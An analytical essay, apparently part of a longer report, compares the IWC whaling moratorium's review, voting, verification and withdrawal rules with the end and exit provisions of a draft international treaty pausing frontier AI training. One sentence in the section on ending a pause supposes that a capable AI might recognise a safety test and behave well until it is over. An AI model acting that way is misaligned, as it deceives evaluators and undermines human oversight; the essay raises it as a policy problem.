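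Scher and colleagues would reply that neither founder has to rely on the Council. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort using their intelligence services, and the Technical Body must give both of them everything it learns. Even if a veto blocked an official finding, China would still have this information and could respond by imposing sanctions, refusing to approve American training runs that need its inspectors' consent, resuming its own training or taking protective action.

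Arms control between Washington and Moscow worked in much the same way. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. Moscow denied the breach until 1989, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In both cases spying revealed the breach without any vote, but the disputes lasted five or six years, and a secret AI project could finish in far less time.

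In 1960 Norway kept quiet about Soviet whaling fraud less for lack of evidence than for fear that speaking up would wreck the treaty. China or the United States might hesitate for the same reason, though probably less, because ignoring a rival's cheating would risk their own security, whereas Norway risked only its whaling industry. Silence would be more likely if both founders were cheating a little and neither wanted to start an argument, much as Japanese observers tolerated Soviet catches while Japan bought the meat. Other members might have no intelligence service able to detect the cheating.

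A panel of inspectors, including some from countries without frontier developers, could publish its findings without a Council vote, and governments could then decide how to respond. This would be better than only barring the accused from voting, which in a Council of two members would leave the accuser as sole judge.

The panel would still need access to the site. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. In a Council of two, the same rule would let the accuser start an inspection alone. The limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain a member that tried to harass its rival with them. The United States and China have both accepted this voting rule for chemical weapons since 1997, although no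 member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

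## How a temporary ban is reviewed and lifted

The states that voted for the whaling moratorium in 1982 adopted it as a temporary measure. Under paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the International Whaling Commission must keep the zero catch limits under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". The Commission had until 1990 to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. A 1998 edition of the Schedule still lists the ban as a "pause in commercial whaling".

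The review had a deadline, but the ban had no end date, so the limit stayed at zero unless members agreed on another. The paragraph left open what the assessment would have to find before whaling could resume.

One reason governments gave for the pause on whaling was that scientists could not calculate safe catches with the methods they had (Hammond and Donovan, 2024, *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*). A better method would remove that reason, so whaling states could reasonably expect science to settle whether to lift the pause.

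### The formula for safe catches

The better method, the Revised Management Procedure, took eight years to develop, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. It covers baleen whales, the group that includes blue, fin and minke whales. Its central formula is the Catch Limit Algorithm, which *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) sets out in full.

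The inputs are each past year's catch and estimates of how many whales are alive, with their margins of error. The calculation has four steps:

1. Scientists reconstruct the stock's history with a simple model. Each year's population is the previous year's, minus the catch, plus natural growth of 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − D²). Here P is the number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow.
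2. Nobody knows the true values of μ and D, or how far the counts are off. So scientists run the model with a wide range of values and give more weight to those that fit the counts better.
3. For each set of values they calculate a catch limit. It is zero if D is 54% or less. Above that, it is 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P.
4. This gives a spread of possible limits, and they choose one from a fixed point in the spread. At the tuning level the Commission chose, 0.72, that point is a little below the middle, at about the 40th percentile.

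Suppose a stock originally had 100,000 whales, μ is 2%, and scientists somehow know both figures exactly.

| Whales alive | Natural growth in a year | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,064 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 1,089 | 216 |
| 75,000 | 931 | 945 |
| 90,000 | 485 | 1,944 |

The stock settles at about 75,000 whales, three-quarters of its original size, because below that level it grows faster than whalers may hunt it, and above that level the hunt slowly reduces it. Aldrin and colleagues got nearly the same result, 74%, in long simulations with imperfect counts. In those simulations, the tuning level made little difference in the very long run. After 300 years, the stock stood at 76% with the Commission's level and 73% with the 0.60 that Norway later adopted.

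With real data, imprecise counts lower the catch limit. Many of the stock levels consistent with such counts are below 54%, where the limit is zero, which lowers the final limit. The designers also gave the counts only a sixteenth of the weight that standard statistical methods would. A whaling state that wants a higher quota therefore has a reason to pay for better surveys.

Scientists tested the formula on simulated whale populations. In some trials the counts were 50% too high, and in others a disaster halved the stock every fifty years on average. They also tested a case in which whalers had reported only half of their past catches. That case mattered because the formula treats reported catches as exact, and by 1994 the Commission knew about the Soviet fraud.

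### The inspection scheme that members never agreed

A safe catch limit is useful only if whalers keep to it. In the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted the catch limit formula but decided not to use it until they had agreed on a wider Revised Management Scheme. They still needed inspection rules that dealt with false reporting, better rules for surveys and a way to keep total catches within the limits. They also had to write all of it into the Schedule, so just over a quarter of the voters could block the formula's use even after the scientists had finished their work.

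Six years later, work on inspection was still unfinished, according to IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000). Some of those involved did not want the work finished. The campaign group Greenpeace, in *Revised Management Scheme vote withdrawn* (2001), praised the Commission for failing to agree on a scheme "that would have led to the resumption of commercial whaling". Britain was one of the governments negotiating the scheme, yet it opposes all whaling apart from limited subsistence hunts, according to UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*. A government with that view had little to gain from a good inspection scheme, because the lack of one was among its best arguments for keeping the ban.

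The whaling states also resisted, mainly over how much control outsiders would have. Henrik Fischer of Denmark, the Commission's chair, proposed a compromise package in 2004. The IWC's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) records its outcome.

| Issue | The chair's proposal | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Moratorium | Lift it once the scheme is agreed, with whaling allowed only under the scheme | Norway wanted it removed at once; Japan objected to a draft that seemed to limit the right to object |
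| Watching the hunt | National inspectors and international observers | Norway wanted to replace its inspectors on each boat with an automatic recorder; Britain, Australia and others said it would miss how the whales died |
| Tracing the meat | National records, with some international oversight | New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drafted a system run by the Commission; Japan said trade was outside its powers |
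| Breaches | A committee to review compliance | Britain wanted the committee to be able to recommend cutting quotas, even to zero |

The chair's package left scientific whaling to a voluntary code of conduct, so it could have continued even if every member had agreed to the package. After a year of meetings, the working group had not reached consensus on a single option for any part of the scheme, and for most parts it had more options than when it started.

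The talks reached an impasse in 2006, which Iceland cited when it resumed whaling. Members tried again in 2010 with a plan to allow limited hunts for ten years under the Commission's control. IWC (2010) reports that catch limits and international trade were the hardest points. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) says that Japan blamed the plan's failure mainly on the demand that it stop whaling in the Antarctic.

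### Three-quarters to impose, three-quarters to lift

Replacing the zero catch limit with another number requires the same three-quarters majority that created it. If 60 members vote, 45 must support a change and 16 can stop it. Supporters of the ban needed the large majority only once, in 1982, and have since needed just over a quarter of the votes to keep it in place.

The table shows how opinion has moved since the ban. All the votes after 1982 were on non-binding texts except the one on Japan's 2018 proposal, which included changes to the Schedule.

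| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Adopt the Moratorium | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| 2006 | St Kitts and Nevis Declaration: the Moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% |
| 2018 | Florianópolis Declaration: keep the Moratorium | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the Moratorium | 37 | 12 | 76% |

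The St Kitts and Nevis Declaration was the whaling states' greatest success in the Commission, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast. Bowman (2008), in *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, notes that several of the governments that voted against the declaration formally dissociated themselves from it. By the next year, new members had shifted the balance of votes back towards keeping the ban.

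In the 2018 Florianópolis Declaration, members gave the Commission the task of restoring whale populations to their pre-industrial levels. The 1994 formula had a much lower target, which was to hold a hunted stock at about three-quarters of its original size. A stock could therefore be healthy enough for whaling under the formula and still fall short of the declaration's goal.

At the same meeting, Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling, setting catch limits for abundant stocks, and allowing some Schedule amendments to pass by simple majority. The proposal failed to win a simple majority, and three months later Japan announced that it would leave the International Whaling Commission.

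In 2024 IWC members approved the *Resolution on Responsibilities Related to Commercial Whaling Activities*, which describes the ban as still necessary for whales to recover fully and as a precaution against other threats to them. Norway voted against it and Iceland abstained, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The three-quarters voting rule also stops the ban's supporters from adding new protections. Kämmerer (2026) recalls in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell one vote short at the 2024 meeting.

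The members met again in Hobart, Australia, in September 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four other states, proposed a programme for the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the proposal on the last day. The proposal for a sanctuary also failed again.

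These votes suggest how the ban would have fared under other rules. If a simple majority could have lifted it, the 2006 vote would have ended it. If the ban had needed a new three-quarters majority to continue, it would have fallen short in 2006, when only 49% of votes supported it, and again in 2018. In 2024 it would have received exactly the 37 votes it needed. Governments might well have voted differently if the result had been binding. Still, the Moratorium has probably lasted so long in large part because the rules keep it in force whenever members disagree.

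### Were votes bought?

Critics have long accused Japan of buying support from poor countries with aid. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned over his government's vote with Japan and said that Japan had used aid as pressure. The following year Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official in Japan's Fisheries Agency, told Australia's ABC that Japan relied on diplomacy and development aid to win support. In 2010 undercover reporters from *The Sunday Times* offered aid to officials from several small states if they would change sides. Some were willing to discuss it, and some said Japan had helped with their travel and hotel costs. Japan has consistently denied buying votes.

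This evidence suggests that aid influenced some governments, but it does not show that Japan paid for any particular vote. Japan gives aid to many countries, and an island state that lives partly from fishing may have its own reasons to defend the use of marine animals. Antigua and Barbuda proposed resolutions in 2022, 2024 and 2026, after Japan had left. A campaigner quoted in eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* saw such behaviour as proof of continuing Japanese influence, though it could also reflect sincere belief. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026) reports that Antiguan officials have argued that whaling should stay open for discussion, while acknowledging their long diplomatic relationship with Japan. In a June 2026 survey, about two-thirds of Antiguans opposed commercial whaling.

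Opponents of whaling had also recruited states without whaling industries before the 1982 vote.

Under a three-quarters rule, buying enough votes to block a change is cheaper than buying enough to make one. In a body of 60 states, 16 can stop any amendment, while lifting the ban would take 45. In the MIRI draft, small states' votes could not decide a threshold, because the Executive Council starts with two members. Pressure would fall on those two governments instead, probably from their own AI companies.

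### Did the Commission break its promise?

Whaling states say that the Commission set a scientific condition, its scientists met it, and the Commission then ignored the result. The record gives this complaint considerable support. The Commission had a method for setting safe catch limits by 1994, and the treaty requires Schedule amendments to be based on scientific findings. Members later justified the ban partly by citing climate change and other threats to the oceans, but the 1994 resolution noted the Scientific Committee's advice that adjusting the method further for environmental change would help little.

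In *International Whaling*, Hovden supports a similar policy from a conservationist position. She argues for regulated hunting of abundant stocks because it would keep whaling states in the Commission and under its supervision.

Opponents reply that paragraph 10(e) promised a review, not a return to whaling, and that the treaty's aims can develop as people learn more about whales and value them differently. In the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, the majority said that opposing all commercial whaling, whatever the state of the stocks, was contrary to the treaty's purpose. Bowman thinks this charge would be hard to prove in law, since the treaty allows the Commission to change catch limits but does not require it to. But he thinks members must consider such resolutions seriously and in good faith, though they need not follow them.

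The International Court of Justice held in 2014 that the Commission's decisions may emphasise one of the treaty's aims over another but cannot alter the treaty's object and purpose. That leaves room for a long ban, but makes it awkward for a government to say that it would never accept whaling.

The opponents have the stronger legal case, because nothing in the text obliges a member to vote for a quota. But the whaling states have more reason to complain about how the other side behaved, because they spent years helping to develop a test whose result would not have changed some opposing governments' votes.

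### Ending an AI pause

The MIRI draft has no end date and provides for a review every three years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". They want proper safeguards in place before anyone builds superintelligence, perhaps in a globally monitored project. Either founder could veto lifting the limits.

This is close to the design of the Moratorium. The ban has a scheduled review but no end date, and it stays in place if the parties disagree. That is the right default for people who think superintelligence could kill everyone. But a government asked to sign would have reason to suspect that a ban "until it is safe" would last until its rival agreed that superintelligence was safe.

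Negotiators could choose a different default. The table compares the main options.

| How the pause ends | If members cannot agree | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | It ends | Developers prepare for the date, then race |
| When members agree that it has met set conditions | It continues | Members dispute the evidence or add conditions |
| At each review, unless members renew it | It ends | One member demands a price for its consent |

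**A fixed date** is the easiest of these to sign, because each government knows how long it is giving up the restricted training. But the date has no connection with safety. Suppose the pause lasts five years and training methods keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. On the day it ends, a training run would achieve as much as one with 243 times the compute would have at the start. The draft's research restrictions should lower that figure, but developers could still spend the five years collecting chips and data. Raising the limit in steps would reduce the rush to train when the pause ends, but each step would come on schedule whether or not safety research had kept up.

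**Measurable conditions** give developers and governments a reason to pay for safety research, much as the whaling formula rewards better surveys. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits of this type, which would hold until developers reached a set milestone. But alignment is much harder to measure than whale numbers. Scientists can count whales from a ship, while a capable AI system might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over.

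The whaling talks also show how members can add conditions after scientists have met the original ones. Suppose a treaty required a method that detects deception in 99% of test cases. When researchers achieved it, a cautious government could ask for tests on larger models, then for better security, then for a new inspection system. Each request might be reasonable, or the government might just want the pause to continue, and other members would find it hard to tell which. Drafters could reduce the problem by specifying at the start which tests apply, who judges them and how far the limit would rise after a pass. They could not eliminate it, because researchers may later discover real dangers that the tests don't cover.

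**A pause that lapses unless renewed** forces members to review the evidence regularly, and may reassure a government that fears being trapped. It is also fragile. If the United States and China each had a 95% chance of agreeing to renew it at every three-yearly review, and decided independently, the pause would have only a 36% chance of surviving ten reviews. Either government could also threaten to let it expire unless it got something unrelated, such as a trade concession. Whaling states used the Alaskan bowhead hunters' quota in much the same way in 2002.

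If members could not reverse the danger, the pause should continue when they disagree. The best version would probably have no end date, but would include published conditions for loosening it one step at a time. At each review, an independent panel could report whether researchers had met those conditions. If they had, the Executive Council could raise the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

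Britain's 2005 paper on whaling suggested setting quotas for three years at a time, after which they would return to zero unless the Commission set new ones. A higher training limit could likewise return to 10^24 FLOP after three years unless the Council renewed it, so that a deadlock would restore the stricter rule. This would work less well for AI than for whaling because the models trained in those three years would still exist, so each increase in the limit would have to be small.

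Either founder could still veto the first step, however favorable the panel's report. Raising the limit automatically when the panel approves would prevent that, but a mistaken panel could then permit a dangerous run that both governments opposed. Requiring a founder that blocks a step to publish its reasons would be safer. However, this might not satisfy a rival that had passed every test and concluded, as Japan did in 2018, that it would never get approval.

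## States that leave or never join

A state that leaves the Whaling Convention, or never joined it, needs no objection, reservation or research permit to hunt whales, because the treaty covers only ships and whaling stations under its members' jurisdiction. Japan left in 2019, more than thirty years after it gave up its objection to the Moratorium.

### Six months' notice

Article XI of the treaty, which the Centre for International Law reprints, makes leaving easy. A member that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June of the same year, without having to give a reason or meet any other condition. The United States, which keeps the treaty's records, passes the notice to the other members, who then have a month to give notice themselves and leave on the same date.

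The extra month other governments get to give notice of withdrawal works like the second objection window in Article V. A government that wants to stay only if its rivals do can leave in the same year they do, so one departure could quickly lead to several.

In 1959, governments used notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool in a dispute over how to divide the Antarctic catch. The Netherlands said it would cancel its notice if members settled the dispute before 30 June, according to the Dutch treaty record Tractatenblad (1959). Japan gave notice on 6 February, too late for the ordinary deadline, so it must have relied on the extra month. It cancelled on 29 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, according to a note in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. The Netherlands and Norway did leave, but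 both had rejoined by 1962.

### Japan's departure

Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, announced on 26 December 2018 that Japan would leave the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and resume commercial whaling in July. Japan would stop killing whales in the Antarctic and hunt only in its territorial sea and its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, according to VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission*.

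The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) attributes the withdrawal to the failure of decades of negotiation and to some members' "absolute position of zero tolerance to whaling". The rejection of Japan's 2018 proposal had convinced the government that states with different views could not coexist in the Commission.

Japan had other reasons to stop hunting far from home. The Japanese conservation group Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018) argued that research whaling had become a problem of the government's own making, partly because of its cost. In October 2018, a committee of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, found that Japan had broken the treaty's rules by landing sei whale meat from the high seas. Those rules apply only to animals taken outside every country's waters, so Japan could avoid them by hunting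 sei whales in its own zone. These reasons are compatible with the official explanation, but they suggest that Japan gave up less by leaving the Antarctic than its opponents might have thought.

The table's catch figures come from the Government of Japan's *Japan's Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2024* and *Japan's Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025*, and its quotas come from the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*.

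| Species | Killed in 2024 | Killed in 2025 | Quota for 2025 | Quota for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minke | 87 | 88 | 144 | 145 |
| Bryde's | 179 | 143 | 153 | 153 |
| Sei | 25 | 35 | 56 | 56 |
| Fin | 30 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Total | 321 | 326 | 413 | 412 |

Japan added fin whales to the hunt on 31 July 2024. In 2025 its whalers killed their full quota of fin whales but only about three-fifths of their minke quota.

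Japan still calculates its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*, Japan raised its 2025 limit for sei whales from 25 to 56 and lowered the one for Bryde's whales from 187 to 154, after a review by scientists who sit on the Commission's Scientific Committee. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan estimates that each limit is below 1% of the stock. Japan also sends the committee its catch data and charters the ship for the Commission's own survey of North Pacific whales.

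The animal welfare group IFAW argues that Japan must still cooperate with the Commission under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That duty exists, but it is loosely defined and does not set a catch limit. The restriction to Japan's own waters is government policy, which a later cabinet could change without asking the Commission.

### Did leaving raise or lower the catch?

Japan kills fewer whales than it did as a member. Its catches in 2024 and 2025 were roughly 40% below its average of about 550 a year under research permits. The entire drop was in the Antarctic, where Japan had been killing about 333 minke whales a year. In the 2017/18 season, 122 of them were pregnant, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Japan to exit whaling agreement* (2018). The North Pacific catch rose from an average of about 220 a year under permits to 326, though it had been as high as 377 in 2005.

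Counting whales also exaggerates the change. Sixty fin whales at about 45 tonnes each weigh as much as 300 Antarctic minkes at nine tonnes each, so the amount of meat may have fallen little, if at all.

Reactions to Japan's withdrawal were mixed. Some conservation groups claimed the end of Antarctic whaling as a victory (Global Voices, *Conservation groups claim victory as Japan leaves IWC and ends Antarctic whaling*, 2019). WWF called the withdrawal a "nefarious precedent", according to Hakai Magazine. In *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018), the Australian government said it was "extremely disappointed", but it now lists a Southern Ocean free of whaling among the achievements of its work in the Commission.

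It is hard to say how much of the fall the withdrawal caused. Demand for whale meat was weak, and Japan might have given up the Antarctic hunt within a few years as a member. But membership also gave Japan a reason to continue, because it could whale only through its research programmes and could not easily end them while arguing that the science required them. Leaving removed that problem. Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* notes that whaling only in Japan's own waters resembled a compromise that some members had proposed years earlier. The Commission had failed to agree on that compromise, and Japan reached something like it by leaving.

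Japan's departure did not lead many other states to leave. Norway and Iceland stayed, and the Commission had 89 members in 2026, according to Kessler.

### From objection to permits to withdrawal

Japan's record seems to support a general claim that closing one route around a ban just moves the activity to another. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure and began whaling under permits in the same year. It redesigned the permits after the 2014 court ruling and left the International Whaling Commission five years later. The first three rows of the table use the commission's *Total catches* and add each Antarctic season's catch to the North Pacific catch for the calendar year in which the season falls or begins.

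| Japan's route | Season | Whales killed | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection, last full season | 1986/87 and 1987 | 2,750 | 100% |
| Permits, first season | 1987/88 | 273 | 10% |
| Permits, highest year | 2005 and 2005/06 | 1,243 | 45% |
| Outside the treaty | 2025 | 326 | 12% |

Japan switched from whaling under its opt-out to whaling under research permits, but lost most of its catch. A permit required a research plan, a new institute and a smaller sample, and Japan needed eighteen years to bring the catch back to just under half of its old level. Closing the opt-out therefore prevented a great deal of whaling, even though the research exemption stayed open.

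The claim is also wrong for several other countries. Of the seven states that voted against the Moratorium, Brazil, Peru and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling without turning to permits, and South Korea tried permits for one season. Only Japan, Norway and Iceland kept switching between ways to continue whaling. All three had governments willing to accept some losses to defend the industry, long after whaling had stopped mattering much to their economies.

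Japan could still issue whaling permits in 2018, and was doing so, so it did not leave because its last route had been closed. The Commission had refused to lift the ban, and the CITES decision had made the high-seas hunt for sei whales harder to continue. It would be more accurate to say that a determined government changes routes when its current one becomes worse than the next, and usually continues the activity on a smaller scale.

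A state that is refused a narrow opt-out may leave a treaty altogether. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and rejoined the same day with a reservation excluding prisoners on death row. The committee rejected the reservation in 1999. The following year Trinidad and Tobago left for good, and the committee could no longer hear new complaints from anyone there, including those the reservation had not excluded.

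### Strict rules or many members

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States obey most treaties most of the time, but Downs and colleagues argue that this is often because the treaties require little. Kenya, for example, complied fully with the Moratorium, but it would not have hunted whales without it. As a treaty gets deeper, a state gains more by breaking it, so the other members need stronger penalties to keep it in line.

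In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer, a professor of international law, compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments don't know how a treaty will turn out, so they will join more readily, or accept stricter rules, if they can leave. But a government can then leave as soon as a rule starts to harm its interests, or threaten to leave to get its way, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 1959. Negotiators try to balance these effects by attaching notice periods and conditions to the right to leave. Helfer also treats reservations as a tool for managing risk, since a state that can exclude one rule may not need to refuse the whole treaty.

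A simple inequality puts these ideas together. A government that weighs only its own yearly costs and benefits will stay in a treaty if

B + qP ≥ C − L

B is what the state would lose if its exit led other members to stop cooperating. P is the penalty for leaving and q is the chance that anyone imposes it. C is the cost of obeying the rules in full, and L is the part of that cost the state avoids through exemptions. The numbers below are invented.

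| Treaty | B + qP | C − L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with an unlikely penalty | 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 | 9 − 0 = 9 | The state leaves |
| Same penalty, with a generous exemption | 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 | 9 − 5 = 4 | The state stays |
| Strict, with a likely penalty | 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 | 9 − 0 = 9 | The state stays |

Negotiators can keep a reluctant state in a treaty by asking less of it or by making it lose more if it leaves. The whaling states of 1946 asked less. For Japan in 2018, B was close to zero, because Australia and Britain were not going to start whaling if Japan left. American sanctions no longer worked, so qP was small too. Permits had kept L high for thirty years, and once they became more troublesome, Japan had little other reason to stay.

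A looser treaty can protect more whales than a strict one. Suppose five states each kill 100 whales a year. Under a total ban, three comply and two leave, so whalers kill 200. If the treaty allows each state 30 whales and all five stay, they kill 150. The same reasoning can fail for AI, because a single model may cause the harm. If the looser treaty allows training runs big enough to be dangerous, all five states could carry one out, rather than only the two that would have left under a ban.

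### Whalers outside the treaty

Before the Moratorium, the larger worry was ships from countries that had never joined the Commission. A ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it. An owner can use a "flag of convenience" by registering it in a country with few rules, no matter who runs the ship. The best-known pirate whaler of the 1970s, the *Sierra*, had a Norwegian captain and hunted in the Atlantic under the flags of Somalia and then Cyprus, neither of which was in the Commission. Activists rammed it off Portugal in 1979, and saboteurs sank it in Lisbon the following year.

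The *Sierra* sold its meat to Japan, a member of the Commission. That gave the Commission some leverage over ships it could not regulate. In the late 1970s it passed resolutions asking members to stop importing whale products from non-members and to stop supplying them with ships and equipment, and Japan banned such imports in 1979. Chile, Peru and South Korea joined at about the same time. They could no longer expect to sell to Japan as non-members, but the United States was also threatening them with sanctions, so it is hard to tell which pressure mattered more.

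Countries outside the whaling treaty now kill very few whales. Canada left in June 1982, weeks before the vote on the ban. The International Whaling Commission lists 16 bowhead whales killed there between 1991 and 2009. Villagers in Indonesia, which has never joined, killed between 4 and 43 sperm whales in most years of the same period, by unofficial counts.

CITES members banned international commercial trade in the large whales to match the Moratorium, as Altherr and colleagues describe. But a country can enter a reservation when it joins CITES or within 90 days of a new listing, and the other members then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan, Norway and Iceland have such reservations for whales they hunt. A sale is lawful only if both the exporting and importing countries have reservations, so Norway and Iceland could sell to Japan but to hardly anyone else. Norway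 also tried repeatedly, without success, to get members to overturn the trade ban.

Demand from a single country, Japan, kept Iceland's fin whale hunt going for years. Iceland's reservation would have been of very little use if Japan had not entered one too.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues try to make an AI pause much harder to leave than the Whaling Convention. The table compares the withdrawal terms in their Article XV with those in the Whaling Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

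| | Whaling Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | About six months | Three months | Twelve months |
| Reason | None needed | "Extraordinary events" that threaten the state's supreme interests | The same |
| Duties before leaving | None | None | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Position afterwards | Free of the rules | Free of the rules, though the UN Security Council may act | Other members may still take protective actions |

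A departing state would have to cooperate while the Technical Body and the Executive Council's members made sure it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. It would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a place the Council approves, or make the chips permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could use the same measures against it as before it left, up to military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A similar rule for whaling would have required Japan to scrap its factory ship before leaving the Commission.

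Article VI restricts the supply of AI chips to states that never join. Members may sell chips to each other with a presumption of approval, but sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment is more sensitive because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The Executive Council must therefore agree unanimously to each transfer, even between members, after considering the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The Council can also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling.

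An outsider could still rent chips in a member country over the internet, under the Technical Body's monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban this too. The case of the *Sierra* suggests adding a rule on buying AI services from developers outside the agreement, since companies in member countries that bought them would be paying for training that the agreement forbids at home.

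Moving a data centre to another country is harder than reflagging a ship, but the centre's owners and engineers can leave. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. A country outside the agreement that already had 10,000 chips could offer jobs to a few hundred of these people.

### Would a great power hand over its chips?

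The duty to remove chips would be legally sound, because it applies while the state is a member. The claim about what happens after the state leaves is weaker, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A country that has left therefore keeps its right to object or defend itself.

Past withdrawals give little reason to expect a powerful state to wait for anyone's approval. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 on six months' notice, using the same "extraordinary events" wording and deciding for itself that the wording applied. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and said that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council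 imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea continued testing.

The twelve months could also help a state that had decided to cheat. The draft requires the state to remove its chips during the year but sets no earlier date for switching them off. If a state with a million H100-equivalents gave notice, shut out the inspectors and ran the chips at half speed, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations before the year ended, roughly 16,000 times the Strict Threshold. A better rule would require the state to switch off every large cluster within days of giving notice and give it the rest of the year to remove them.

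An honest government would have a more serious objection, which is that Article XV could force a state that had kept the rules to give up its chips while its rival kept training. The United States and China would each most likely leave because of evidence that the other was cheating. No government would give up its chips in that situation, and one that foresaw the problem might refuse to sign. Drafters could exempt a state that leaves over another member's serious breach. The Vienna Convention already allows a state to suspend a treaty in response to such a breach, at least toward the state responsible. But the United States and China would then each claim that the other had cheated first, and either could veto a finding by the Executive Council.

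The inequality gives a more hopeful reason for the founders to stay. Japan lost almost nothing when it left, because the other members kept to the ban. If China left an AI pause, the United States would almost certainly resume training, and China would lose the American restraint that had made the pause worth joining. B would be large for both countries, so neither would need much of a penalty to keep it in. This holds only while each government thinks a race would leave it worse off. A leader who believed that six months of unrestricted training would bring a decisive lead would see a large gain from leaving. That gain would be part of C, which would grow if cheaper training methods made the lead easier to reach.

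The clause could discourage smaller states from joining, because a country that signs and later leaves must give up its chips, while one that never signs keeps those it has. Article I of the draft is meant to remove this advantage by reserving potentially dangerous chips for members, but a country that stays out has not agreed to it. Helfer's insurance argument applies here, since a government unsure about the agreement might prefer to stay out if leaving later would do it too much harm. Members would have to penalize countries for staying out as well as for leaving, or offer enough chips and security in return for joining.

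Scher and colleagues describe some ways to make withdrawal harder that would work without the departing state's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could each have a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Members could also put the largest data centres in third countries. These measures would work much better than a promise to hand over chips. But a rival could also use the switch during a crisis over Taiwan, which would shut down hospitals and banks that run on those chips as well as any forbidden training. The secure hardware also does not exist yet, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop it.

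### Chipmaking and open weights

The ban on chip sales should work against a country that cannot make its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, and that one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced of them. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. But an embargo would work slowly. A country that left with 100,000 H100-equivalents and lost a fifth of those remaining each year would still have about 51,000 after three years, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days at half their peak speed.

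China is the hardest case because it has its own chip industry. Within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone. This shows that denying China chips would delay it without stopping it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs uses the same example to argue that the world can no longer stop frontier AI, but a country that can make phone processors may still be unable to make enough advanced chips for a training cluster. If China left the agreement with its factories intact, it could keep expanding. The duty to remove chipmaking equipment would therefore matter more than the duty to remove chips, but China would be even less likely to obey it.

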